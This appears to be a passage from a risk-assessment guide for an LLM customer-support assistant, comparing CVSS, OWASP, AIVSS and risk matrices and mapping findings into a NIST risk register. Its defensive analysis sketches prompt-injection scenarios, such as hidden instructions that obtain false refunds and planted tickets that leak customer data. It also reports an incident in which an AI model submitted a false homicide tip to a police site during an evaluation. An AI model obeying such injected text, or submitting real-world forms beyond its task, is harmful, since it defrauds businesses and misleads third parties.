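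The effect is even smaller for more serious flaws, because there is less room above the base. At a base of 9.4, the same improvement lowers the score by about 0.06 points.

The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology has a similar problem. It treats intrusion detection as one of eight likelihood factors, so going from no logs (scored 9) to active detection (scored 1) lowers the average by one point. For refund fraud, the likelihood would fall from 7.5 to 6.5 and stay high. Detection does affect likelihood, because it may stop an attacker who needs many attempts, but its main benefit for the retailer is to end a fraud sooner, which should be scored under impact.

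An assessor could instead score missing monitoring as a separate vulnerability. OWASP does this in a case where logs from several agents are missing or incorrect. It gives the case a base score of 5.3, for a low integrity effect, and a final score of 8.3. With that base score and the support assistant's factor sum of 5.0, Gap B would score 7.6.

So Gap B is worth either 0.3 points or 7.6, depending on where the assessor puts it. Neither number is very useful, because CVSS describes what an attacker gains by exploiting a flaw, and an attacker gains nothing from missing logs alone. Missing logs matter because they can let another attack, or an honest error, continue for longer.

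It is better to rate a detection gap by the scenarios it prolongs. For each scenario, the assessor estimates the loss with the organisation's current detection time and with the detection time it could achieve. If the difference is material, the gap takes the scenario's current rating. Otherwise, the scenario does not count towards the gap's rating.

For the retailer:

- Refund fraud costs about $320,000 if it lasts thirty days and $30,000 if it lasts one, including the response. The impact drops from moderate to low, so the difference is material and Gap B takes the scenario's medium rating.
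- The data leak barely counts, because early detection cannot undo the copying.
- A planted ticket that misinforms customers reaches more of them each day. The rating depends on how many read it and what they do as a result.
- For attacks that run up the bill for model calls, the monthly spending limit already restricts the cost, but an early alert could prevent the assistant from shutting down.

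Gap B therefore starts at medium. At $10,000 a day plus $20,000 for the response, the loss reaches $500,000 after 48 days. If a planted test refund went unnoticed for longer than that, both the impact and the gap's rating would be high.

Although Gap B is rated medium, the retailer has a reason to fix it before every high gap is closed. Logs of tool calls would provide evidence for revising the other preliminary ratings. The worksheet should state this reason separately instead of inflating Gap B's score.

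### A false tip that stood for 81 days

A 2026 case shows how a detection gap can prolong an error without causing it. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled out a form indicating it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

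The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Fortune reports that the police then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That description fits what the police found in the case of the police tip. But the outcome depended partly on a spam filter that Anthropic did not operate. If the tip had reached investigators, they could have spent weeks on a false lead, with nobody who knew its origin correcting it.

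An assessor rating this gap in advance would have had to decide whether to rely on such a filter. The preliminary rating should assume that the recipient won't catch the error unless someone has checked that it will.

The case also has two weaknesses that need separate ratings. The first is that nothing stopped the model from submitting the form. This resembles Gap A, where software outside the model fails to check an action. The second is the long delay, which resembles Gap B. Better monitoring would not have prevented the first tip, but it could have led to an earlier correction and prevented similar submissions later.

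The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to notify the police. The retailer should also measure both. If a reviewer finds on the first day that the assistant has emailed a customer's address to a stranger, but nobody tells the customer for a month, the customer is in danger for that month.

### Starting ratings for common gaps

The ratings in this table are suggestions for an application like the support assistant, which handles customers' data and can spend modest sums. They apply until the assessor has scored the relevant scenarios.

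| Gap | Starting severity | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software checks tool arguments (Gap A) | High | A tool can make large payments or change many records at once | The tools only read public information |
| Nobody reviews tool calls (Gap B) | Medium | A test refund goes unnoticed for more than 48 days | Staff notice it within two days and can stop further refunds |
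| Only the prompt limits who receives emails | High | The model can read health or payment data | Software restricts emails to the address on the account, and lookups to that customer's orders |
| The ticket search does not check access rights | High | Tickets contain identity documents or medical details | The index contains only public help pages |
| No limit on the total refunded per day | Medium | The approval threshold rises well above $200 | Every refund needs approval |
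| Staff approve refunds from the model's summary alone | Medium | Single refunds can reach thousands of dollars | The screen shows order details straight from the database |
| Outsiders can extract the system prompt | Low | The prompt contains a password or customer data | Testers find nothing in it that helps an attacker |
| No usage limit per user | Medium | An outage would stop orders as well as support | Alerts let staff block the source before service suffers |

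## Do different assessors agree, and do the ratings predict harm?

The severity ratings for Gaps A and B depend on one assessor's choices, and a second assessor with the same facts might choose differently. Even if everyone agreed on a rating, it might not predict which gaps attackers will use. Researchers have studied both problems, but mostly for ordinary software flaws.

### How often CVSS users disagree

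The most detailed evidence concerns CVSS 3.1, the version before the current one. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who rate flaws with CVSS and had done so for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant rated four flaws from written descriptions.

The table shows how they split on some of the metrics. Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random choices would produce, so 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

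| Question | Split | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Does an attack through code planted in a web page need a user to act? | 58% yes | 0.02 |
| Does an attack through a malicious link need a user to act? | 76% yes | 0.25 |
| Does a flaw in Google Chrome count as a network or a local attack? | About 70% network | 0.33 |
| Does a flaw in Adobe Acrobat count as a network or a local attack? | About 60% local | 0.21 |
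| Does the flaw affect anything beyond the vulnerable component? (five flaws) | About 60% no | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Assessors could also disagree in the retailer's case, over whether a customer has "acted" when their question retrieves a planted ticket. That decision determines whether the attack path's CVSS base score is 6.9 or 5.3.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these 59 people, 68% changed the severity level of at least one repeated flaw. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed.

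The ratings were least stable for a missing protection, a cookie setting that would make one type of attack harder. Of the 27 people who rated it twice, 15 changed the severity level. Some participants thought the missing setting should score zero because its absence does no damage by itself. One picked metric values until the score looked right. Gaps A and B are also missing protections, so this result is the most relevant to the retailer.

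Typical agreement is probably better than these figures suggest, because Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and flaws that experts had called troublesome. CVSS 4.0 has also replaced the worst metric, shown in the table's last row. But hard cases can't explain all the disagreement. Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 384 people that used mostly random flaws, and 38% of its ratings differed in severity from the NVD's.

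People who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate. Those who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

### Agreement on AI and LLM findings

Newer studies mostly report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond Automation* (2026) found much better agreement than the CVSS survey did. The study collected 128 distinct findings from penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) by 40 people and one autonomous AI agent. Independent severity ratings matched on 115 findings, or 89.8%. The reported kappa of 0.859 implies that about 28% agreement would be expected by chance. A version of kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement was 0.912, so the raters were seldom far apart.

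The difference may be partly because these findings came from actual tests, while the CVSS participants had only short descriptions of cases chosen for their difficulty. If so, the retailer's ratings should become more consistent once someone has attacked the assistant and shown the effects.

Agreement also depends on what assessors are asked to judge. For *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security judged whether each of 50 findings matched a known flaw and agreed on all 50. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), two people sorted 100 security advisories into the categories of OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.76.

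Assessors can disagree even when they use written criteria. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers graded models' answers to security questions with a rubric and reached a kappa of only 0.41 on one set and 0.42 on another. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a single reviewer labelled the 1,200 reference cases for OWASP's incident data, so agreement could not be calculated.

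None of these studies had several people rate the gaps in one working LLM application, as the retailer's assessors do. The closest evidence is the 90% agreement on tested findings, and agreement on untested gaps is probably lower.

### Can the scores tell LLM attacks apart?

Even perfect agreement between assessors is of little use if every attack receives a similar score. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 published attacks on LLMs, eight from each of seven types, using four methods, including CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology. The scores varied little from attack to attack, and the researchers concluded that many of the methods' factors do not suit attacks on LLMs.

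The scoring method may have contributed to this. Three language models scored each factor, the researchers averaged and rounded the scores, and people then checked the reasoning. Averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The attacks were also general techniques, not tied to a particular application, so they had no definite impact to score.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) found more variation among flaws in agent skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The average CVSS 4.0 score ranged from 1.84 for data exposure to 4.54 for memory poisoning. A language model that reviewed the same skills labelled the data exposure cases suspicious despite their low scores. The two methods conflict, and there was no record of actual harm to show which was right. CVSS can also score data exposure much higher, since the retailer's data leak has a base score of 8.7.

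### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

A likelihood and impact matrix can mislead even when assessors agree on the inputs. Cox (2008) observed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and then examined their mathematics.

Two invented risks show the problem on the retailer's own matrix:

| | Events per year | Loss per event | Score | Expected annual loss |
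|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 1.2 (likelihood 4) | $60,000 (impact 3) | 12, high | $72,000 |
| Risk Y | 0.9 (likelihood 3) | $450,000 (impact 3) | 9, medium | $405,000 |

The matrix ranks X above Y, although Y costs more than five times as much per year. X is just above a boundary between likelihood levels and Y is just below it, while their very different costs fall within the same impact level. Cox calls this loss of detail range compression. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) recounts Cox's estimate that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

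The result can be worse than guessing if frequent risks tend to be cheap and rare ones expensive, as Eight to Late (2009) explains in another post on Cox's paper. Suppose a simpler matrix splits likelihood at a 50% chance per year and impact at $500,000. A risk is rated high if it is above both cut-offs, medium if it is above one and low if it is above neither.

| Risk | Rating | Expected annual loss |
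|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of losing $150,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
| 15% chance of losing $600,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
| 40% chance of losing $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |

The matrix ranks the risk with the largest expected loss last, whereas choosing at random would get such comparisons right half the time. An LLM application may well have risks like these, with small mistaken refunds every week and a large data leak once in many years.

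It can be sensible to rank risks by something other than expected loss. A company that could not survive a $600,000 loss has good reason to put the second risk first. That reason doesn't apply to X and Y, because Y is worse both per event and per year.

### Why arithmetic on levels misleads

The numbers from 1 to 5 in a matrix are ordinal, which means they rank the levels but don't show how far apart they are. Multiplying them assumes distances that nobody has measured.

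Renumbering the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 keeps them in the same order but can reverse the ranking of two risks. Under the old numbers, a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 5 scores 10, and one with likelihood 3 and impact 3 scores 9. Under the new numbers, the same risks score 2 × 6 = 12 and 4 × 4 = 16.

Multiplying the level numbers may be wrong even if the levels have known sizes. The retailer's money bands rise tenfold with each level. If the likelihood bands did too, the expected loss would depend on the sum of the two level numbers, because multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. A risk rated 1 and 5 would then have the same expected loss as one rated 3 and 3, since both pairs add up to 6, but their matrix scores are 5 and 9.

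Averaging has a similar defect, as an early version of AIVSS shows. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS base score with the agent factors. One threat had a base score of 8.9 but an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. The agent's abilities should have made the threat more serious, but including them lowered its rating from high to medium. Version 0.8 adds an uplift instead, and the same inputs give 9.3, or critical. An AIVSS score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number.

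### What AIVSS admits about its own numbers

OWASP's rule against averaging also applies to summaries, so a report that gives an application an average AIVSS score of 6.2 breaks the rule. The average could hide one critical finding among several minor ones.

OWASP treats scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal, but considers a difference meaningful if it crosses a boundary, such as the one between 6.8 and 7.2. This rule is workable for sorting findings, but a small difference is no more reliable when it crosses a boundary. For example, the retailer's refund fraud is rated high only because its score of 6.97 rounds up to 7.0.

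The provisional factor for strong mitigation, 0.67, is based on agreement among the framework's designers, not yet on data from real deployments. Changing it would affect some findings more than others. With strong mitigation, the retailer's refund fraud would stay medium at any factor from 0.48 to 0.82. The data leak would score 6.3 at the present factor, but 7.0, which is high, at a factor of 0.75.

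### Severe flaws that nobody exploits

A severity score describes what could happen if someone exploited a flaw, but not how likely that is. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). Researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, and VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has 1,363 entries for 2026 so far (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

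High scores are a poor guide to which flaws get exploited. *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* (Heaton, 2026) compared 400,837 public vulnerabilities with a list of confirmed exploitation. Of the 54,012 that scored 9.0 or more, 626 (1.2%) had been exploited. Of the 1,733 exploited flaws, 188 scored below 7.0, so a company that fixed only flaws scoring 7.0 or more would have left those 188 open.

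The scores still give some information about which flaws attackers exploit. Heaton's totals imply that attackers had exploited about 0.3% of the flaws outside the critical band, so a critical flaw was between three and four times as likely to be on the list. This ratio may overstate how well the scores predict exploitation, because Heaton used current scores, and scores tend to rise after publication.

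All these percentages are rough. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not report exploited flaws as a share of published ones, partly because more organisations can now issue vulnerability numbers, which raises the number of published flaws but not the number exploited. Attackers have also had little time to exploit recent flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days from publication to known exploitation. Catalogues also miss attacks. Baines's *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (2026) describes eight exploited flaws in medical-records software, none of which was in the US government's catalogue.

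The 1.4% figure covers numbered flaws in products that many organisations run, so the retailer should not use it as the likelihood for Gap A, a weakness in one private application that will never appear in a catalogue. That likelihood depends on how easily a fraudster can discover the refund tool and profit from it. A catalogue entry also doesn't measure harm, because it records that a flaw was exploited but not how much any victim lost.

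### Matrices, ranges and decision trees

Defenders of risk matrices say they are quick to use. Talbot (2018), a writer on risk management, argues that they keep a workshop on track, direct attention to the highest priorities and start discussions that can be more useful than the rating. Talbot also notes that Cox did not call for abolishing matrices, but advised using them "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments".

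This is a fair argument against banning risk matrices. A team with an hour to sort thirty findings can use a matrix to set aside the trivial ones, but it doesn't help them rank findings with similar risk. X and Y would still come out in the wrong order, however good the discussion was, unless someone recorded the amounts of money involved.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing levels with ranges of values and probability distributions, as FAIR does. Ranges in dollars and events per year can be multiplied, which solves the arithmetic problem with levels. A range such as "once in one to five years" also leaves less room for misunderstanding than a verbal description of likelihood. Eight to Late cites research in which people understood such descriptions very differently, even with guidance on what the words meant. But the numbers still come from people's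 judgment, so two fraud teams could give the retailer different ranges.

Decision trees produce an action instead of a score. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the assessor's answers to a short series of questions determine the action. A US government directive of June 2026 uses a similar procedure for federal agencies. As Cornelißen describes it, the agency asks whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or full control. The answers determine how long the agency has to fix the flaw. In the worst case, it has three days and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

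The catalogue question is no use for a private assistant, so the retailer would need its own tree. An illustrative one could have three questions:

1. Can an outsider set off the scenario? If not, wait for the next scheduled assessment.
2. Does any software outside the model limit the harm? If not, switch off the tool until it does.
3. Could the loss still exceed $50,000 before anyone notices? If so, fix the gap within 30 days. Otherwise, fix it in the next planned release.

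With these questions, the retailer doesn't have to decide whether a score of 7.0 is really different from 6.9. For the data leak, it would stop at the second question and switch off the email tool. For refund fraud, the $200 threshold lets it move past that question, but the likely loss of $320,000 sets a 30-day deadline.

A tree makes the decision rule visible, but someone still has to choose the questions and cut-offs, and assessors can disagree about the answers. Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their three language models against existing human ratings of nine known flaws. The models matched every CVSS value for seven of the flaws, but every SSVC value for only one. The comparison is small, and the models may have seen the published CVSS scores in training, but it gives no reason to assume that SSVC answers are more consistent than CVSS values. A tree can't show which of two 30-day fixes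 saves more money. OWASP is developing an SSVC method for AI agents to use alongside AIVSS.

### Practices that the evidence supports

Two people should rate each gap separately before they compare answers. This takes little extra work for a worksheet of ten risks. With the 90% agreement reported in *Beyond Automation*, they would have about one rating to discuss. If they disagreed as often as the CVSS users did with their own earlier ratings, they would have about four. Comparing answers won't reveal a mistake that both people make.

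Assessors should write down a reason for each rating, so that two who disagree can find out why. If they disagree about whether refunds go through a check, they can test it. If they disagree about whether a customer who triggers a planted ticket has "acted", which a test can't settle, they should look up the rule in the documentation, write down their reading of it and apply that reading to every later case.

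Assessors should keep the documentation open while they work. In the CVSS survey, people who had read it gave better ratings. Reading may not be the cause, since careful people may simply read more, but it takes only a few minutes. Assessors should also settle narrow factual questions, such as whether the refund software checks who owns an order, before they choose a severity.

A few months later, the same assessors can rate some of the findings again without seeing their first ratings. If nearly half of the ratings change, as they did in the survey, management should treat neighbouring severity levels as interchangeable.

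To learn whether its ratings predict harm, the retailer also has to keep them and compare them with later fraudulent refunds, misdirected emails, and how long planted test refunds go unnoticed. One application will produce few serious incidents, so the comparison may take years and should include near misses. It should also cover the gaps rated low, because a company that investigates only its high-rated gaps won't find the ones it underrated.

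## How do the findings become entries in a risk register?

The worksheet for the support assistant holds ten risks with their mitigation statuses, several loss estimates, and preliminary severities for Gaps A and B. Managers cannot weigh a "high" severity for Gap A against a warehouse fire or a lawsuit, so the findings need the same form as the company's other risks. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides a NIST template with twelve fields. An organisation can add or drop fields, as long as it uses its chosen set consistently.

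### The twelve fields

| Field | What it records | What feeds it for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number that identifies the entry | The next free number. The worksheet has nothing to contribute here |
| Priority | The entry's rank among the others | The exposure rating, adjusted for the company's objectives |
| Risk description | A short account of the scenario | The worksheet's scenarios, with the gaps as causes |
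| Risk category | A theme for sorting and combining entries | The company's own list, such as "fraud" or "customer data" |
| Current likelihood | The chance of the scenario before any further response | The fraud team's estimate of events per year |
| Current impact | The consequences if there is no further response | The business impact estimate |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | The two fields above |
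| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | A proposal based on the gaps |
| Response cost | The estimated cost of the response | Quotes and staff estimates for closing the gaps |
| Response description | What the organisation plans to do | The worksheet's notes on what evidence would change each status |
| Risk owner | The person accountable for the risk | A manager with authority over the process, often not the engineer who found the gap |
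| Status | How far work on the entry has got | "Open" for a new entry |

A risk's OWASP number makes a poor category because it can change with each edition and would not group a fraudulent refund with the company's other fraud losses.

The retailer needs a thirteenth field for mitigation status, separate from the register's status field. The two are easy to confuse because the definition of the status field, the "current condition of the risk and any subsequent activities", could cover both. In NIST's sample register, however, the status values are "open", "closed" and "updated". One entry, for a natural disaster that cuts communications, is marked "closed" because the company buys insurance for $125,000, although the disaster is as likely as before.

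For a lost computer, the sample register multiplies a likelihood of 0.8 by an impact of 0.7 to get an exposure of 56%. The impact has no unit, so the 56% is neither a probability nor a sum of money. A footnote in the same guide defines exposure as the total loss multiplied by its probability, which gives an amount in dollars. The retailer should record both that amount and the level from its matrix.

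Evidence and assumptions go into a separate risk detail record, which keeps the register short. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) includes a template for this record, with fields for the affected assets, the source and path of the threat, the vulnerabilities, the primary and secondary impacts, dependencies, and a follow-up date. The retailer can also store the worksheet's row numbers, the test results and the AIVSS scores in the record. The template has no field for mitigation status either, so the retailer would have to add one or use the comments.

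### Turning gaps into scenarios

If the retailer copied its worksheet line by line, the register would contain entries such as "no validation of tool arguments" and "no monitoring". Nobody can give these a meaningful likelihood, because the controls are already missing. The harm is also unclear until someone says what could happen as a result.

*Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) advises risk managers to look for vulnerabilities and assessment findings listed as risks, and to remove them after talking to the register's owner. If nobody has first turned a finding into a scenario, removing it may also remove the risk from the register.

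To make the conversion, the assessor asks of each gap what could happen that the missing control would prevent, limit or shorten. The assessor then groups the answers by event. One gap can contribute to several events, and one event can depend on several gaps:

| Scenario for the register | Worksheet rows | Role of Gap A | Role of Gap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster obtains refunds that the retailer does not owe | 3, 10 | Lets false requests through | Prolongs the fraud |
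| The assistant emails customers' data to a stranger | 2 | Lets the lookup and the email through | Delays the warning to customers |
| A planted ticket gives customers false information | 5 | Lets the planted text reach the model | None directly, since it concerns tool calls |
| An attacker uses up the monthly spending limit, and the assistant shuts off | 6 | None | Removes the chance of an early alert |
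| The assistant misreads the returns policy and pays wrong refunds | 7 | Lets mistaken requests through | Lets the error continue |
| The search shows one customer another customer's ticket | 9 | Lets retrieved text through unchecked | None, because no tool call is involved |

Rows 3 and 10 of the worksheet describe the same fraudulent refund, once as excessive agency and once as improper output handling, so they become one entry. Row 7 also ends in a wrong refund, but it stays separate because honest mistakes may be frequent and cheap while fraud campaigns are rare and expensive, and a single likelihood could not describe both.

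The other three rows stay in the worksheet. Row 1, prompt injection in general, stays there because it is a cause of several scenarios. Rows 4 and 8 stay because they are mitigated, and Quinn and colleagues accept that an organisation may leave out risks with very low exposure if it applies the same threshold everywhere. The assessor should then check that every gap appears in at least one entry or has a written reason for being left out.

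### Writing the description

In their guide to identifying risks, Quinn and colleagues build a description from four elements: an asset, a threat, a vulnerability and an impact. They recommend a cause-and-effect format. For an LLM application, this sentence pattern works:

> Because [gaps], [a person or an error] could cause [event], leading to [harm to the business or its customers].

A poor entry for the retailer would be "Prompt injection in support assistant (LLM01), high". It names a technique, and a manager could not estimate from it how often the company would lose money, or how much. A good entry would be:

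> Because no software checks whether a refund is owed and nobody reviews refund requests, a fraudster could use hidden instructions to obtain false refunds, costing the retailer about $10,000 a day until someone notices.

The good version gives a finance director something to question. Is $10,000 a day plausible? Who would notice?

NIST's own sample register does not always follow the advice. Its first entry is just "PC stolen from the reception area", with no consequence given, so the reader cannot tell whether the rating covers the price of a computer or the loss of everything stored on it.

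### Current, residual and target risk

An entry can describe the same scenario under different assumptions about controls. Inherent risk is the risk with no controls, current risk is the risk with the controls that work today, and residual risk is what would remain if the planned response also worked. Target residual risk is the level management wants to reach.

NIST's wording makes it easy to confuse which controls a risk estimate should assume. In the template, likelihood is estimated "before any risk response", but according to a later passage in the same guide, estimates should account for "existing and planned controls". The detail record has fields for likelihood and impact "before controls", under a heading about current risk. An assessor could take these phrases to mean no controls, existing controls, or existing and planned controls together.

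The retailer should base the current fields on the controls in place today, as it does for the mitigation status. It should record a plan's expected effect in the residual fields.

The table applies this to refund fraud. For illustration, it assumes that refunds would average $1,000 without the approval threshold and that the planned checks would cut successful campaigns to one every ten years.

| Risk | Controls assumed | Campaigns per year | Loss per campaign | Annual loss |
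|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | None | 0.5 | $1.52 million | $760,000 |
| Current | The $200 threshold | 0.5 | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| Expected residual | The threshold, refund checks and daily monitoring | 0.1 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Target residual | Whatever is needed | No separate target | At most $50,000 | At most $10,000 |

The planned response should save $157,000 a year, the difference between current and expected residual risk. If the assessor had entered inherent risk in the current fields, the saving would have appeared to be $757,000, because it would have included the risk reduction the threshold already provides.

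The detail record also includes the likelihood and impact measured after the response, next to the expected values. In this example, the team might find that staff take three days, instead of one, to stop a planned test of the refund controls. At $10,000 a day plus $20,000 for the response, the loss per campaign would be $50,000. The measured result becomes the current risk when the next assessment begins.

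### Using a severity score without counting mitigation twice

An AIVSS score may already include mitigation. Refund fraud scores 8.4 without mitigation and 7.0 after applying the factor of 0.83 for partial mitigation. If a risk manager receives the entry "7.0, partially mitigated" and multiplies by 0.83 again, the score falls to 5.8 and the rating drops from high to medium, although nothing about the assistant has changed.

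The same error is harder to spot when different people produce the score and the loss estimate. Someone might turn the score of 7.0 into a 70% likelihood and multiply it by the $320,000 loss. This would count the $200 threshold twice, because it lowers the score through the mitigation factor and lowers the loss by keeping each refund small. The 70% would also be meaningless, because an AIVSS score does not measure how often something happens.

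Using the unmitigated score does not solve the problem, because it includes the CVSS base score, which reflects how easy the attack is. That ease also affects likelihood, so multiplying the score by a likelihood would count it twice.

The conversion should therefore go back to the scenario:

1. List the controls that demonstrably work today.
2. Estimate likelihood and impact with those controls and no others.
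3. Combine the two into the exposure rating.
4. Store the AIVSS score in the detail record, with its version and mitigation factor, as evidence about the gap.

It helps to note which estimate each control affects. The threshold limits the size of each refund, so it lowers the impact estimate. A check on who owns an order blocks attempts, so it lowers the likelihood estimate. Monitoring affects both, and an assessor can count each effect once.

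OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology is easier to transfer to a register because it rates likelihood and impact separately. However, its likelihood factors include intrusion detection, and the retailer's loss estimate already assumes thirty days of undetected fraud. Leaving that factor out avoids counting detection twice and lowers the average likelihood score for refund fraud from 7.5 to 7.3, which is still high.

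If the impact still rests on technical effects alone, the assessor should mark the entry as provisional.

### Two complete entries

These entries use the twelve fields and four additions. The names, the costs of the software changes and the residual estimates are illustrative. The leak estimate is the earlier one for 20,000 customers' records.

| Field | Refund fraud | Customer data sent by email |
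|---|---|---|
| ID | 1 | 2 |
| Priority | 2 | 1 |
| Risk description | Because no software checks whether a refund is owed and nobody reviews refund requests, a fraudster could use hidden instructions to obtain false refunds, costing the retailer about $10,000 a day until someone notices | Because no software restricts the assistant's lookups and emails and nobody reviews them, an attacker could have other customers' names, addresses and orders emailed to a stranger, endangering customers and leading to investigations, penalties and lost trust |
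| Risk category | Fraud | Customer data |
| Current likelihood | 3: about once in two years (range: once in five years to once a year) | 3: about once in two years, assumed equal to refund fraud for lack of data |
| Current impact | 3, moderate: $320,000 per campaign (range: $8,000 to $1.86 million) | 4, high: 20,000 customers and about $3.8 million |
| Exposure rating | 9, medium: $160,000 a year | 12, high: about $1.9 million a year |
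| Response type | Mitigate | Avoid at first, then mitigate |
| Response cost | $40,000 once for the refund checks, and $60,000 a year for monitoring | $50,000 once for the restrictions, plus staff time while the email tool is off. Entry 1 carries the monitoring cost |
| Response description | The refund software checks the order, its owner and its eligibility. Staff review tool calls daily, and unusual ones set off an alert | The retailer switches off the email tool. It returns once software limits lookups to the current customer's orders and emails to the address on the account. The monitoring in entry 1 covers both |
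| Risk owner | Marta Lind, head of payments | Tomas Adeyemi, head of customer service |
| Status | Open, response proposed | Open, response proposed |
| *Added:* mitigation status | Partially mitigated | Unmitigated |
| *Added:* gaps | A and B | A and B |
| *Added:* expected residual risk | 4, low: once in ten years, $30,000 per campaign | 4, low: once in ten years, up to ten customers and $20,000 for an investigation |
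| *Added:* target residual risk | Low, and at most $10,000 a year | Low, and never more than ten customers |

The dollar figures for the leak don't include the danger to customers when a stranger learns their addresses. The detail record should describe that harm in words so that nobody judges the entry by its annual loss alone.

Gap B appears in both entries. In the refund entry, it raises the loss per campaign. In the leak entry, it mainly delays the warning to customers. It also makes the leak's likelihood estimate less reliable, because the retailer could not tell whether such a leak had already happened.

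The shared monitoring cost belongs in only one entry. If it appeared in both, the register would show $120,000 a year in spending when the retailer plans to spend $60,000.

A single entry shows only part of the benefit of monitoring. Once the refund checks cut fraud to one campaign in ten years, monitoring saves only $29,000 a year on refund fraud, less than half its price. A manager who reads only entry 1 might therefore reject it, even though it also helps with leaks, honest mistakes and the spending limit. The detail records should link every entry that the same response would improve.

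### Combining registers from several systems

A large retailer may have dozens of LLM applications and a register for each. In their guide to combining registers, Quinn and colleagues describe three phases: aggregation, normalisation and analysis.

Aggregation puts the entries from all systems in one place, so each needs an ID that shows its source. For example, entry 1 from system A becomes A-1. Managers should still be able to open the original entry, because the combined version leaves out detail.

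Normalisation gives the entries the same columns and scales. The guide suggests renaming columns, mapping one set of values onto another, and multiplying likelihood by impact where the combined register has only an exposure column. Mapping levels by name alone is risky. If the marketing team calls a $20,000 loss "high", copying that word into the company register would place the loss in the band from $500,000 to $5 million. The retailer should choose the level from the dollar amount.

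The guide also allows default values, such as "N/A" or "0", for missing columns. For a missing loss, the retailer should write "not estimated", as in the worksheet.

Analysis merges similar entries and resolves differences between them. Three departments might each describe the theft of sensitive documents, and one entry could represent all three. The guide warns that the combined description must still specify the type of information at risk, because likelihood and impact may differ by type. The retailer could combine the entries for two customer-service assistants that hold the same kind of order data, but it should not merge them with the entry for a personnel assistant that holds salaries.

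Teams may also have chosen different responses to the same risk. If two teams mitigate it and one accepts it, the combined register can have a row for each response or one row that lists both. The difference may be reasonable, for example if the team that accepts the risk has no real customer data in its system, but someone should find out why the teams chose differently.

One method the guide suggests for combining estimates from separate registers can badly understate the total. It takes the lowest value as the best case, the highest as the worst case, and the mean of the others as the most likely. Suppose the retailer runs separate copies of the support assistant in three countries, each with 0.5 fraud campaigns a year at $320,000 per campaign. Because the estimates are identical, the combined entry also shows 0.5 campaigns and an annual loss of $160,000, but the company should expect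 1.5 campaigns and a loss of $480,000. The method describes a typical system, so a company-wide entry needs the sum of the annual losses.

### Many applications, one model supplier

Adding up expected losses is still not enough when one failure can affect many systems. Suppose twelve of the retailer's applications use the same hosted model. Each team estimates a 10% chance per year that an outage at the supplier stops its application for a day, at a cost of $30,000. On the retailer's matrix, each risk has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 2, for a low score of 4.

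If the company register includes only risks rated medium or higher, it will leave out all twelve entries. But an outage at the supplier would stop all twelve applications on the same day and cost $360,000, which is a moderate impact. The combined risk therefore scores 2 × 3 = 6, which is medium, and belongs in the register.

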